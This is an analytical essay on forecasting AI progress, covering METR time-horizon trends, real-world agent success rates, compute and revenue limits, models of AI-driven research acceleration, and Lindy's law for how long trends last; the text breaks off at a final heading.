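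The result matters more for the future, because nobody knows the shape of f beyond about 30 hours. If f is flat between a week and three months, a small gain in ability could extend the horizon from a week to three months, but if f is steep there, the horizon could stall while ability kept rising. Cotra suggests that many long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, which amounts to a guess that f flattens.

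### From test tasks to ordinary work

Even if the unit were good, METR's tasks might not resemble the work people care about. METR's Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, listed its limitations in January 2026. Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. They are similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceive the screen poorly. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

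A software trend can't show when AI will be able to do such work unless someone has measured the gap between the two horizons. If the gap is a hundredfold and both horizons double at the same rate, which is not guaranteed, the other field is 6.6 doublings behind. This is a lag of two years at 3.6 months per doubling, or almost four years at seven months.

METR's test design may also favour the models. It mostly designs tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, so it could be selecting the kind of work that AI is about to learn. Companies can also train their models on similar tasks if a computer can score them. Kwa writes that to avoid any overestimate of performance, METR would have to build more realistic training settings than the companies do. The tasks are also self-contained and, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, need much less context than a typical task in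 the middle of a larger project.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is much harsher, concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Much of the case rests on differences METR itself describes between its tasks and real work. A computer must be able to score the answers, which leaves little room for value judgments. The AI never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to use a limited resource well, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Witkin adds that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

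The complaint about the sample applies more to the level of the horizons than to their doubling time. Kwa passes on a more troubling version from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured times, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the measured speedup in 2025. Kwa still stands by the long-run slope. Witkin is right that a forecast about jobs needs other evidence, but "almost nothing" goes too far, since the 2025 trend gave a fair idea of how much better later models would do on similar tasks.

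Reliability is another weak point. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. Kwa largely agrees. Some work isn't worth handing to a model that succeeds less than 98% of the time, because a failure is costly or hard to notice. With β equal to 1, METR's formula puts the 99% horizon at 1/99 of the 50% horizon, or about seven minutes for a model with a 12-hour horizon. That figure is little more than a guess, because the formula has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit the top of the success curve separately from the rest.

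Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, more than METR's whole set of 228. Almost none of the tasks could be broken. If 2% of them were, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

In its November 2026 update, METR tested models on some tasks that a computer cannot score. According to Newsroom America's summary of an account in MIT Technology Review, one task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

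METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades have an order but no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them or say how many more such steps would produce a good evaluation designer. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

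### What OpenAI and Google find in their own work

OpenAI and Google now publish figures on how often AI agents succeed at real tasks that their staff give them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares these figures with the forecasts, starting from 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

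Naam then estimates what METR's test would have led us to expect. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, five points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, the expected horizon is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times the real one at Google:

33 × 16 minutes ≈ 8.8 hours

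41 × 9 minutes ≈ 6.2 hours

Closing a 33-fold gap would take five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's report gives success rates by kind of work and by task length. The table combines these figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same research.

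| Work given to agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives broader categories, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Length seems to matter less than the kind of work. In October, success was 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks twice as long, a drop of 11 points, whereas the highest and lowest rates in the table are 54 points apart. Some of the 54-point gap may come from length, if monitoring requests tend to be short. Still, the time a task takes a human seems to predict its difficulty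 for AI less well inside OpenAI than on METR's test.

The best reply to Naam is that the tasks probably changed along with the models. OpenAI warns that as its agents improved, staff may have started giving them different work. Its September report had already found researchers delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Suppose agents' success rises from 80% to 90% on easy requests and from 20% to 40% on hard ones, while the share of hard requests goes from 20% to 60%. Overall success then falls:

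0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%

Agents' average performance can fall even as they improve at every kind of task, if researchers start sending them harder requests. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two requests of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The average could also rise without any improvement in the agents, if researchers learn which requests the agents can handle and stop sending the rest.

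The two sets of hours may also measure different things. METR's times resemble those of outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If OpenAI's task lengths are the times its own researchers would need, its 16 minutes corresponds to between 80 minutes and 4.8 hours on METR's scale. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold, but finds that the actual gap is much larger. The gap is that large if METR's figure is taken as 8.8 hours, but 8.8 hours is an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on METR's own chart is about four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure, and the contractors' slowness could explain a gap of that size. Google's nine minutes is harder to explain this way, because even 18 times that is only 2.7 hours.

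An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to bad requests. Take a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, and suppose that nobody could fulfil 15% of the requests it receives. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it now has to succeed at 94% of the feasible ones:

0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94

With β equal to 1, it can do that only on tasks of up to 15 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon therefore falls from one hour to 15 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from four hours to 2.8 hours. If 20% of the requests were hopeless, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but the result depends heavily on how many bad requests there were. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which adds another source of error.

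Naam makes a strong case that agents now fail at researchers' real tasks far more often than someone reading METR's chart would expect. The claim that real ability is growing much more slowly than on the chart is less certain, because it depends mainly on the 80% figures.

### A check on paid projects

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, avoids several of these problems. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had both scored about 21%.

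This is good evidence that AI has improved at more than artificial software puzzles. But a freelance project is easier to hand over to AI than a job, because it comes with a brief and ends with a finished product.

The index is also a warning about extrapolation. Its score grew 16.5-fold in a little over a year, a doubling about every three months. At that pace it would pass 100% around March 2027, which is impossible. A percentage can grow exponentially only while it is small. Here are three ways to project the same two scores to late 2027, assuming that the past year's change repeats itself:

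| What repeats | Change over the past year | Score in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Points added | 38.8 points | 80% |
| Multiplication of the odds | 27-fold | 95% |
| Multiplication of the score | 16.5-fold | 682% |

We can rule out the last row by arithmetic. The data give no reason to prefer 80% to 95%, but the difference would matter to a client deciding whether to keep hiring people.

### From a trend to a named ability

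A long trend in time horizons is a good reason to expect later models to do longer tasks of the kind METR sets. But a forecaster who concludes that they will have a particular ability, such as doing a researcher's job, has to say what would count as having it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate or limit how much help the system can get. According to the same report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI may well have met its definition, but an employer who needs the work done successfully nine times out of ten without supervision would need a stricter one.

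The forecaster also needs evidence that the proxy and the ability have moved together. For example, Kwa says that to estimate from time horizons how much AI speeds up research, we would have to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing the remaining work by hand. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because even if the AI needs help half as often, the remaining failures are probably more complicated and take longer to fix.

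OpenAI could provide better evidence by saving 500 real requests and giving the same ones to each new model, with researchers grading the results without knowing which model produced them. This would keep the mix of tasks constant. With 500 requests, the margin of error would be about four points either way, so a rise like the one from 23% to 46% would be easy to detect. The company would have to keep the requests and their solutions out of the models' training data. If success on the requests rose regularly with the time horizon over several models, and that pattern correctly predicted the next model's result, a forecaster could use METR's trend to predict research ability with some confidence. If horizons doubled twice and success barely moved, METR's measurements could still be accurate for its own tasks, but forecasters couldn't use them to predict when AI will be able to do the research.

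## What drives the growth, and can it continue?

A growth trend deserves trust only while its causes persist. Two of the main causes of AI progress are the computing power that companies spend on training and the efficiency of their methods. Forecasters often multiply them to get "effective compute", meaning the computing that older methods would have needed to produce the same model:

E = C × S

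Here E is effective compute, C is the computing actually used and S is the efficiency of the software. E is the product of C and S, so their annual growth factors multiply. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of progress in methods, in which the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 6, 7.5 or 8 months. The middle estimate is about a threefold gain a year, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year and doubles every 3.1 months. If training compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time would rise to 7.6 months, and the slowdown would not be visible in the trend beforehand.

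### Computing power and the money to buy it

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Epoch AI attributes the much faster growth of 2023 to a surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Nvidia met with its new H100 chip. Growth may recently have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the Google-designed AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, although the number of chips rose by 65%.

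Training compute can't grow faster than the supply of chips for long. Suppose a company's largest training run uses 1% of the world's AI computing. If the run grows fivefold a year and the world's total grows 2.5-fold, the run's share doubles every year and passes 60% in six years. Some companies reached a similar limit in 2025. Each new GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much computing as the one before, but GPT-5 used less for pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) than its predecessor. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year. Another hundredfold increase would have used about half of them for three months. If the supply of computing grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about five years to grow a hundredfold.

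Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than chip sales. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the combined capacity of all chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling every five and a half months. Much of the rise came from newer chips, which are better suited to this work, and Epoch expects growth to slow.

The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. One former record holder, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. Three more years of doubling would multiply its computing power by 35. With today's chips, a data centre that large would cost $1.2 trillion and draw 39 gigawatts. For comparison, all the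 AI computing in the world now draws tens of gigawatts. Better chips will reduce both figures, but to keep cost and power at New Carlisle's level, they would have to provide 35 times as much computing power per dollar and per watt.

A lack of money may limit growth before a lack of electricity does. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed an analysis which found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. A company in that position can keep expanding only by borrowing, selling shares or drawing down its savings, so growth then depends on what investors expect.

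A company can also decide to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its scaling for safety reasons. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time. Nobody could have predicted that decision from past data on computing power.

### Revenue on course to exceed world output

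AI companies hope to pay for much of this out of revenue, which has grown even faster than computing power. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), an account of the company's securities filing, gives revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is growth by a factor of 12. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or $30 trillion a quarter. If growth continued at the same rate, Anthropic's revenue would reach that level after

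ln(30,000 / 17) / ln(17 / 1.4) ≈ 7.48 / 2.50 ≈ 3.0 years

or in the autumn of 2029. (Output counts only the value a company adds, so revenue could in principle exceed it, but nobody expects that of a single firm.) We don't need to know the true ceiling to conclude that growth must slow soon. Even if Anthropic could never take in more than a tenth of world output, it would reach that limit only 11 months earlier.

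Revenue growth had already slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. At the second-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would pass world output in about two years, and at the third-quarter rate it would take nearly five. The company had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter level, so it is counting on much more growth.

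The combined revenue of several companies can also grow faster each year when each company's growth rate is constant. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If two companies with revenues of 9 and 1 grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. At these rates, the total can never grow more than tenfold a year, so anyone who extended the acceleration would eventually forecast too much revenue.

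### Data, methods and researchers

Training data has to grow along with computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a company that enlarges its model and its data equally needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much data each year to use five times the computing power. A leading model in early 2024 was trained on 13 trillion tokens; at that rate, one in early 2027 would need about 145 trillion. People don't write new text nearly that fast. Companies can reuse text, generate it with other models, or train on problems that a computer can check, and METR expected no serious shortage of data at Anthropic over the following year. But such problems are easier to produce in programming than in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

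There is no obvious limit to how much methods can improve, but they don't improve steadily in every field. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) collects measurements from several fields. The computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. For Go, it halved every four months. But in a survey of computer algorithms in general, close to half of the algorithm families had barely improved over several decades.

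Some gains from new methods happen only once. A type of training that uses 1% of a company's training budget can grow a hundredfold before it uses the whole budget, and after that it can grow only as fast as the budget. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful answers, grew rapidly in this way in 2024 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, credits it with much of the faster growth in time horizons and calls a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 the most likely outcome. The slowdown had not come by November, when METR estimated a doubling every 3.6 months, about as fast as the trend the post expected to fade.

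The supply of human researchers grows much more slowly than the supply of chips, and each improvement takes many hours of their work. METR (2026) estimated the cost of that work using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI model to estimate the effort behind each step (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% of speed, with most of the hours spent on ideas that failed.

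METR then let six AI models try to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. Two made real progress, of about 1% and 1.5%. The same gains would have cost between $2,500 and $3,750 if people had made them, so the AI agents were good value only for small budgets. METR calls the spending level at which people become cheaper the "expenditure horizon", and estimated it at between zero and $3,300 for the six models. The models tested were older than the best models of December 2026, and new improvements are hard to find in a record that people have already improved 82 times.

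### When AI improves AI

If AI could do all of this research, each improvement would increase the supply of researchers. Eth and Davidson ask what would then happen if the number of chips stayed fixed. The loop resembles Kremer's account of population and ideas, with more efficient software in place of more people.

In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling is harder because the easiest ideas have been used. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers, which take two researchers three months. The third needs 18, which take four researchers four and a half months, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and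 a half, the third takes just over a month, and all the remaining doublings fit within eight months of the start.

Suppose each doubling requires m times as much research as the last. The number of AI researchers also doubles each time, so each doubling takes m/2 times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if m is below 2 and slows if m is above 2.

Eth and Davidson express the same condition with a number r, the number of times software doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles:

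S ∝ Rʳ

Here S is the software's efficiency and R is all the research done to date. With AI doing the research on a fixed number of chips, R grows at a speed proportional to S, which gives

dR/dt ∝ Rʳ

Growth is therefore hyperbolic if r is above 1, exponential if r equals 1, and slower than exponential if r is below 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula, assuming the first doubling takes a month.

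| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Improvement in software after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 13-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 46-fold |
| 1 | the same | 4,096-fold |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | formula reaches infinity after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | formula reaches infinity after 3.4 months |

Real software would run into physical limits before it became infinitely efficient. Progress slows throughout in the rows below 1, but a 46-fold gain in one year, from systems that could already do all AI research, would still be a large change.

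We can estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of software efficiency by that of total research effort. Epoch AI's central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields included 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raise the figure for AI because these measurements leave out new abilities, then lower it because past researchers had more chips every year. Their final range is roughly 0.5 to 2, which in the table corresponds to anything from a 13-fold gain in a year to an explosion within four months.

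The main disagreement is about how much the computing needed for experiments limits acceleration. Suppose research depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, so that doubling the labour alone multiplies the output by √2. Acceleration then requires r/2 > 1, or r > 2. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of experiments that fit on the chips, both inputs grow together and r only has to exceed 1. They point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. I find this reply convincing for ideas that work equally well at every size, but some ideas help only in large models, and testing those would still take a lot of computing.

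Training also takes time, so if every new generation needs three months of it, the doublings can't shrink to days. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training instead of enlarging the model, which would delay explosive growth without necessarily preventing it. This reasoning applies fully only once people no longer do an essential part of the research.

### How much faster is progress now?

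Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that each researcher's output therefore more than doubled, provided that the code is as good and as concise as before. In a simple model where research output is code^α × other work^(1−α), eight times the code doubles the output if α is a third and other work stays the same. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion, and the assumption that the code is as good and as concise is a strong one, because AI can easily write long programs.

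METR investigated Anthropic more directly in an 11-week study, which METR published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave it internal benchmark scores, figures on training and computing, and about 15 interviews with staff. Long quotations in thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, set out the main result. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. (Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) quotes this wider range as 1.5 to 2.5.)

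The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so "1.9 times as fast" means 1.9 times as many index points per year. If a fixed number of points still corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon now doubles in about half the time it used to. Much of the evidence for the speed-up comes from models the public can't use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October.

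METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, a figure that CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* describes as uncertain. If the figure is right, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not account for how long it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

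Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the public version and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 1.9-fold speed-up is easier to assess, since it comes from a series of scores, but its cause can't be inferred from them. In informal polls, which METR considered unreliable, staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive. Even if they were right, progress would not necessarily be 12 times as fast, because research also has to wait for experiments. If progress grew with the 0.26 power of labour, a twelvefold increase in labour would produce the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured.

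Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

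In an interview published on 29 November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's account, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, can't settle the matter, because AI's contribution may have grown since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have counted help that didn't raise the overall rate. I give the October report more weight because it describes a measured index. That report makes it harder to assume that progress speeds up whenever AI writes most of the code, but it doesn't refute METR's result, since AI could be speeding up one company and not yet another.

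### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, before any training in reasoning. It uses the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, much like the surprise score for talkie. On OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began solving important open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

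Most of the recent fall happened in 2026. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would lead us to expect the opposite. They have the form

L = L₀ + a·C^(−k)

where L is the loss, L₀ is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text, C is training compute, and a and k are positive constants. Each further doubling of C therefore lowers the loss by less than the last one did. A sevenfold speed-up requires either an enormous increase in computing or better methods.

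OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. METR estimates that AI played a much larger role at Anthropic. AI's role may really differ between the two companies, but they also measure different things. Anthropic's scores include gains from reasoning and other later training, which OpenAI's loss measure leaves out.

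The loss figures may also be unreliable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi explains that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the record may not correct for this. There is little test data, and Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. The share of avoidable loss removed also depends on the unknown floor, L₀. If L₀ is zero, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a sixth of the avoidable loss, but if L₀ is 0.6, it removed almost half.

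On the same record, GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Time horizons still grew enormously in between, mainly because reasoning and other later training arrived in time to keep the overall trend going as improvement in prediction almost stopped.

### A lasting acceleration or a one-off gain?

Suppose an index of AI capability rose 10 points a year until October 2025, then 19 points in the following year. A single breakthrough could have added the extra nine points, or AI assistance could have raised the rate for good. If the feedback loop is strong, the rate could keep rising. The forecasts for the year to October 2027 are very different:

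| What happened | Rise in the next year |
|---|---|
| One-off gain | 10 points |
| Lasting increase in the rate | 19 points |
| The rate rises by the same factor again | 36 points |

After six months, the first two forecasts are only four or five points apart, which is similar to the margin of error in Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A single new model in early 2027 would therefore do little to distinguish the three cases, but several models over a full year should be enough.

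The rise of reasoning models shows that a speedup critics could reasonably have called a one-off can partly last. Growth on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled from April 2024. Epoch AI later found a sudden jump in addition to the steeper trend for reasoning models, so part of the speedup was temporary and part of it lasted. It couldn't isolate the cause, because companies also began using more computing to answer questions and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

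To identify the cause this time, Anthropic could randomly assign its best internal model to half of a set of similar research projects and a model from 2025 to the other half, giving both halves the same number of chips. If AI accounts for most of the speed-up, the projects with the older model should fall well behind. The comparison would measure only the better model's direct help, because ideas from the projects using it would also reach the others.

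Companies could also record the effort behind each successive gain. If three successive doublings of efficiency take 100, 150 and 225 units of research, m is 1.5, and fully automated research would accelerate. If they take 100, 300 and 900 units, m is 3, and progress would slow even with AI doing all the work. The record would have to include the computing used for experiments and the work on failed ideas, which took up most of the time in the NanoGPT contest. A period with a fixed supply of chips would be the most informative, because software gains could not then come from larger experiments.

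## How long do growth trends last?

A forecaster who understands the causes of a trend too poorly to say when they will run out may have little to go on except the trend's age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for such cases in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The idea came to him in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If he was seeing the Wall at a random moment in its life, there was a 50% chance that that moment fell in the middle half. If a quarter of its life was over, the Wall had 24 years left, and if three quarters were over, it had two years and eight months. Gott told a friend that the Wall had an even chance of lasting for a period between those two limits, and it fell 20 years later.

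The same reasoning works for other probabilities. Suppose a trend has lasted s years and will last F more, so that a fraction s/(s + F) of its life is over. If now is a random moment, this fraction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next y years if F is less than y, which means that the fraction is above s/(s + y). The chance of that is

1 − s/(s + y) = y/(s + y)

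When y equals s, the trend has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. This is Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long shows would run.

In the Astral Codex Ten post on sigmoids, Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's law as the default for anyone who claims no understanding of what drives AI. He dates the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%. The arithmetic is right, since 2/(7 + 2) is about 0.22. But Alexander also writes that we might expect another seven years "on average", and under this formula seven years is the median. The average is infinite. To calculate it, we add up the chances s/(s + y) that the trend is still going after y more years. Up to any given y they come to

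s·ln(1 + y/s)

which grows without limit. A seven-year-old trend has a 1% chance of lasting another 693 years, and even longer lifetimes are likely enough to make the average infinite. One way to get an average of seven years is to square each of the chances. The trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is under three years.

### Is now a random moment?

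The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary choice, and other dates are just as defensible.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth on Epoch AI's index, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

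The last row is there because Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, and speeding up counts as a change. His 22% therefore includes the chance that AI progress accelerates, which would not reassure someone worried about AI. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) objects to drawing precise probabilities from so little data, and the spread from 13% to 50% supports the objection.

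People also don't come across trends at random. They tend to notice growth when it is steep and widely discussed, which may be late in the trend's life. If we only notice trends in the second half of their lives, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years doubles from 22% to 44%. But specialists may notice a trend early, and if a seven-year-old trend is still in the first half of its life, it will last at least another seven years. So we have reason to doubt the 22% figure, but we can't tell from this whether it is too high or too low.

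Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend a weaker version of Gott's idea. If you knew nothing about geysers and came across two, one that had been erupting for ten minutes and one for years, you would be much more surprised to see the second one stop. They conclude that greater age is often evidence of a longer future, even when Gott's exact numbers are wrong. But if a tour bus takes you to see a geyser start, its age is no evidence of how long it will last, because you would have seen it at that age in any case.

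### When we know more than the age

The 95% version of the rule predicts that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Gott (2007) reports in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that this was right for 295 of 312 world leaders who were in office in May 1993, or 94.55%, and for all 40 New York shows in his sample that had since closed. Those are good results, but the range is enormous, running from about two months to 273 years for a seven-year-old trend.

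A forecaster who knows more about the subject can give a narrower range. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. Gott also made an estimate from term limits, the chance of re-election and the fates of earlier presidents, which gave between 226 and 2,796 more days. Clinton served 2,795 more. Gott agrees that such information should take precedence over the rule where it exists.

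The physicist Carlton Caves thinks the rule is unjustified in most of the cases where Gott applies it. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) imagines a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and who wakes to find that 20 have passed. Gott's rule would give the prisoner a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes, but the prisoner knows that exactly ten are left.

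In 1999 Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department, and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching that age, and Caves offered odds of 2:1 in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole group. Caves (2008) reports in a follow-up that all six had died and that he would have won every bet.

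Caves argues that Gott's reply gives away the problem. About half the dogs in any large group are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give an old dog an even chance of doubling its age. Once we know the age, the chance of lasting another y years is

N(s + y) / N(s)

where N(t) is the share of similar things that last at least t years. This equals Gott's s/(s + y) only if N(t) is proportional to 1/t, so that half of the things that reach any given age go on to double it. Dogs don't behave like that, because they have a typical lifespan. Caves accepts the rule as the best bet when we can't identify any such time scale.

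Lindy's law ignores at least one relevant fact about an exponential trend, its doubling time. Suppose AI's time horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and keeps growing for seven more years, the median the law predicts. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about 33 years of full-time work. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 84,000 years. The law gives both trends the same chance of lasting that long, although the faster one would probably need far more computing power and would reach any upper limit much sooner. A forecaster should therefore consider how many more doublings a forecast requires, as well as how many years the trend has lasted.

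### Growth that outlasted the forecasts

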